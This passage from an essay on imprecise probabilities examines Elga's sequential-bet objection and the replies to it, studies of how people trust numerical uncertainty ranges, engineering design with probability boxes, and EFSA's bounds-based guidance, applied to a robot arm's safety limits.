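If the probability of H is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet's lowest expected value is below zero, so someone who follows Γ-maximin and considers the bets separately refuses both. That person evaluates A as if H were likely and B as if H were unlikely. E-admissibility and maximality allow refusing each bet on its own, so they seem to allow refusing both.

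Elga considers several ways out. One is to evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the range, 0.45, so a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too thin for a precise probability, it should also be too thin for a precise price.

Another proposal is that refusing bet A should narrow the person's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that they then accept B. But they would be changing their opinion without new evidence, which Elga compares to becoming confident of rain because one has put on a poncho.

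A person might instead refuse A while planning to accept B, and then do so. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. By the time she considers B, A is gone, and her choice has the same consequences as if she had never been offered A. He argues that if she could rationally refuse B in that case, she can rationally refuse it now. For the same reason, he rejects a rule under which each refusal is rational but refusing both is irrational.

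### What the replies establish

The best reply to Elga uses Γ-maximin, the rule of maximising minimum expected utility, which Sahlin and Weirich defend in *Unsharp sharpness*. Suppose a person who follows this rule looks ahead before deciding on A. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, whereas A alone could have an expected value as low as −$5. If they refuse A, they will refuse B as well and end up with nothing. They therefore accept both bets and collect $5.

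The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga has acknowledged this point in an erratum. It also notes Bradley and Steele's objection that the rule gives counterintuitive answers in other problems. The operator who declines a free review because of dilation is another awkward case.

Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem for E-admissibility in the same way. A person may refuse A because they intend to take B, which is a sensible plan if H is likely, but the rule also lets them refuse B when it is offered. Bradley and Steele accept this and argue that a rule can be legitimate even if it permits both refusals. Their position is easier to accept when the person didn't know B was coming.

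Another answer treats imprecise belief as vagueness. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that this avoids Elga's conclusion. On one version of the idea, it is vague which single probability the person has. However that is made precise, they should accept at least one bet. So they definitely should accept at least one, although there may be no definite answer about which.

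The harm from these bets is also limited, because Elga's bettor only misses a sure gain, whereas the Dutch book argument for precise probabilities was about people who accept a sure loss. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that Γ-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality all avoid sure loss in a specific sense. A bet is favourable here if the rule requires the person to take it when the only alternative is no bet, and no finite collection of favourable bets can lose money in every case. If one did, its total expected value would be negative under any distribution in the set. At least one of the bets would then have a negative expected value under that distribution, so the rule wouldn't have required it.

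Elga's argument therefore doesn't show that imprecise beliefs are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that even if every decision rule failed, the fault might lie in the rules rather than in the account of belief. But the argument should still concern an organisation that makes decisions one at a time.

### Approvals that come one after another

Suppose a factory's committee judges that the probability of the specified stopping distance being wrong is between 0.1 and 0.8. In January, engineers propose buying equipment for a fast production line, which will earn $15,000 if the distance is right and lose $10,000 if it is wrong. In February, another team proposes equipment for a slower line, which will earn $15,000 if the distance is wrong and lose $10,000 if it is right. A cautious committee that judges each proposal alone will refuse both, although accepting both would earn $5,000 whether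 the distance is right or wrong.

If the committee sees both proposals in January, it can solve this by considering them together, but it must also keep track of what each one depends on. Adding the separate worst and best expected values gives a total anywhere from −$12,500 to $22,500, although the real total is always $5,000. A form that records only an interval for each proposal omits those dependencies.

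The difficult case is when nobody in January knows that the second proposal is coming, so the committee can't plan for it. A committee with a single probability would still accept at least one proposal, because it would use the same number both times. Two departments that never speak to each other could do equally well if they shared that number. This is a practical advantage of a single probability, and none of the replies to Elga removes it. An organisation could adopt one number as a policy for repeated small decisions, without claiming that the evidence determined it.

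Missing a sure gain is usually tolerable when the loss is money and the alternative is an accident, but less so when the proposals are safety measures. A committee could reject one sensor because it helps only if the specification is wrong, and another because it helps only if the specification is right, leaving people unprotected in both cases.

The opposite danger is approving too much. Ten monitors that each have an upper bound of 0.002 all meet a limit of 0.005, but the probability that at least one of them leads to harm could be as high as 0.02. Single probabilities add up in the same way. To control its total risk, a factory has to set a limit on the total as well as on each machine.

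### How people respond to ranges

Engineers and officials sometimes fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

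In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, another also saw a numerical range, and the third saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

| What people saw | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
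| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers by 0.28. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.17 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant, and barely changed trust in the writers. A second experiment replicated the result for trust in the number, but not the verbal statement's effect on trust in the writers.

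A much larger study gave similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others read that the percentage was uncertain. The range slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. In a further study of 2,309 people in Britain, numerical ranges again had minimal effects, including for projections of future deaths. Verbal statements of uncertainty could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

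Kerr and colleagues also cite a less reassuring experiment, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths had less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Still, their own samples are large and varied enough to give good reason to think that publishing a range reduces trust only slightly.

This evidence favours numbers over a vague caveat such as "it could be higher or lower". It doesn't count against a written list of defeaters, which is far more informative than such a caveat. The ranges in these experiments also came with a central estimate. A safety report that gives only "0 to 0.02" is harder for readers to use, and the experiments didn't test that format.

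People also seem to pay little attention to how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range for some participants. In an analysis that also included verbal versions of this change, the size of the uncertainty had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Smaller uncertainty produced slightly more trust than the original amount, but the largest uncertainty didn't produce significantly less. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without more context, people may not have known whether the ranges were large or small.

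A wide interval may not warn readers on its own. An operator who sees "0 to 0.02" may not realise that the upper end is four times the limit of 0.005. Assessors should put the limit next to the interval and say which assumption would bring the upper end below it.

Readers can also push assessors toward intervals that are too narrow. In experiments published in 1995, the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster showed people pairs of interval estimates along with the correct answer. People often preferred a narrow interval that just missed the answer to a wide one that contained it. Yaniv and Foster proposed that people trade accuracy against informativeness. This can make sense in everyday life, where a guess of 40 minutes for a 45-minute journey is more useful than "between five minutes and five hours". The same preference is dangerous when the question is whether an arm will stop in time.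 If a manager rewards assessors for sounding informative, the assessors may leave out the part of the range where accidents happen.

### Engineering design with few tests

Jason Aughenbaugh and Christiaan Paredis tested the quality of decisions, which is a separate matter from trust, in a computational experiment on pressure vessel design. A simulated designer had only a few measurements of the steel's strength and had to choose dimensions that balanced the cost of the vessel against the cost of failure.

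The designer either fitted a single normal distribution to the measurements and treated it as correct, or used a probability box, which contains every normal distribution whose mean and variance fall within chosen limits. Those limits can come from confidence intervals, so they are wider when there are fewer measurements. When the imprecision was large, the probability box led on average to designs with higher expected utility. *Managing Uncertainty in Engineering Design using Imprecise Probabilities* (Aughenbaugh, 2006) also reports a benefit for a high-risk design with few samples.

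These results favor using bounds rather than a single fitted distribution, but a careful Bayesian wouldn't use that distribution either. Suppose the designer tests five pieces of steel and sets the working stress three sample standard deviations below their average strength. The fitted normal distribution gives a failure probability of about 0.0013. A standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior, which accounts for uncertainty about the true mean and variance, gives about 0.026, roughly 20 times as much. With 30 tests, the Bayesian figure falls to about 0.003. So much of the advantage of bounds may come from accounting for the small sample, which a Bayesian can also do with a single probability.

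Bounds also take more work to produce. Aughenbaugh weighs the effort of creating and using a model against its benefit to the final product. Aughenbaugh and Paredis warn that when the engineering model is a black box, the available methods for carrying bounds through it need too many simulations to be practical for design work. The extra work may be trivial for a small monitor with a handful of uncertain quantities, but for a whole factory it could determine which method people use.

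### Bounds in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, offers a test outside the laboratory. Its 2018 guidance on uncertainty asks scientists to quantify, as far as they can, the combined effect of the uncertainties they have identified. Instead of an exact probability, they can give what the guidance calls an approximate probability, which is either a range or a statement that the probability is above or below some value.

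The guidance includes a scale that links words to ranges. "Likely" means 66% to 90%, "extremely unlikely" means 1% to 5%, and "almost impossible" means 0% to 1%. A fixed scale keeps readers from interpreting the same word differently, provided they look at it. But even the lowest category would be too broad for the robot's operator, because it extends to 1%, twice the limit. The guidance lets experts choose other ranges, and an assessor of a verified system would have to do so.

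EFSA's guidance also recommends a simple form of probability bounds analysis. Suppose people near the robot walk faster than 2 metres per second with a probability of at most 0.002, and the arm takes longer than 0.15 seconds to stop with a probability of at most 0.002. A person can cover more than 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 metres while the arm is stopping only if at least one of those things happens. The probability of that is therefore at most

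0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004

Like the Fréchet bounds, this needs no assumption about dependence, and it doesn't need a full distribution for either quantity. An engineer could do it by hand, which makes it much easier to adopt than methods that need special software.

When EFSA's scientists can't give even a rough range for an uncertainty, they have to describe it in words and state their conclusion as conditional on assumptions about it. For the monitor, an assessor might write "at most 0.004, assuming that 0.3 metres is the right stopping distance". This is honest, but the condition now covers the specification error and the number doesn't, so an operator who reads only the number will miss what may be the largest doubt.

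EFSA's panels and units tested a draft for a year before the final version, so the method has had to work for scientists with many kinds of expertise. Its adoption is better evidence that assessors can produce bounds than that the bounds are accurate or improve decisions. Van der Bles and colleagues name EFSA among the organisations committed to openness, and note that such efforts have been criticised for their possible effects on public opinion.

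EFSA also keeps assessment separate from decision. Its scientists estimate the risk, and the European Commission and national governments decide how to respond. This suits bounds because the scientists don't have to choose between Γ-maximin and a less cautious rule. But someone has to make that choice, and the scientists need to know which limit matters before they start. If an operator's limit is 0.005, narrowing a range from 0–0.02 to 0–0.01 doesn't help the operator decide, but a panel that proves "at most 0.004" can stop there.
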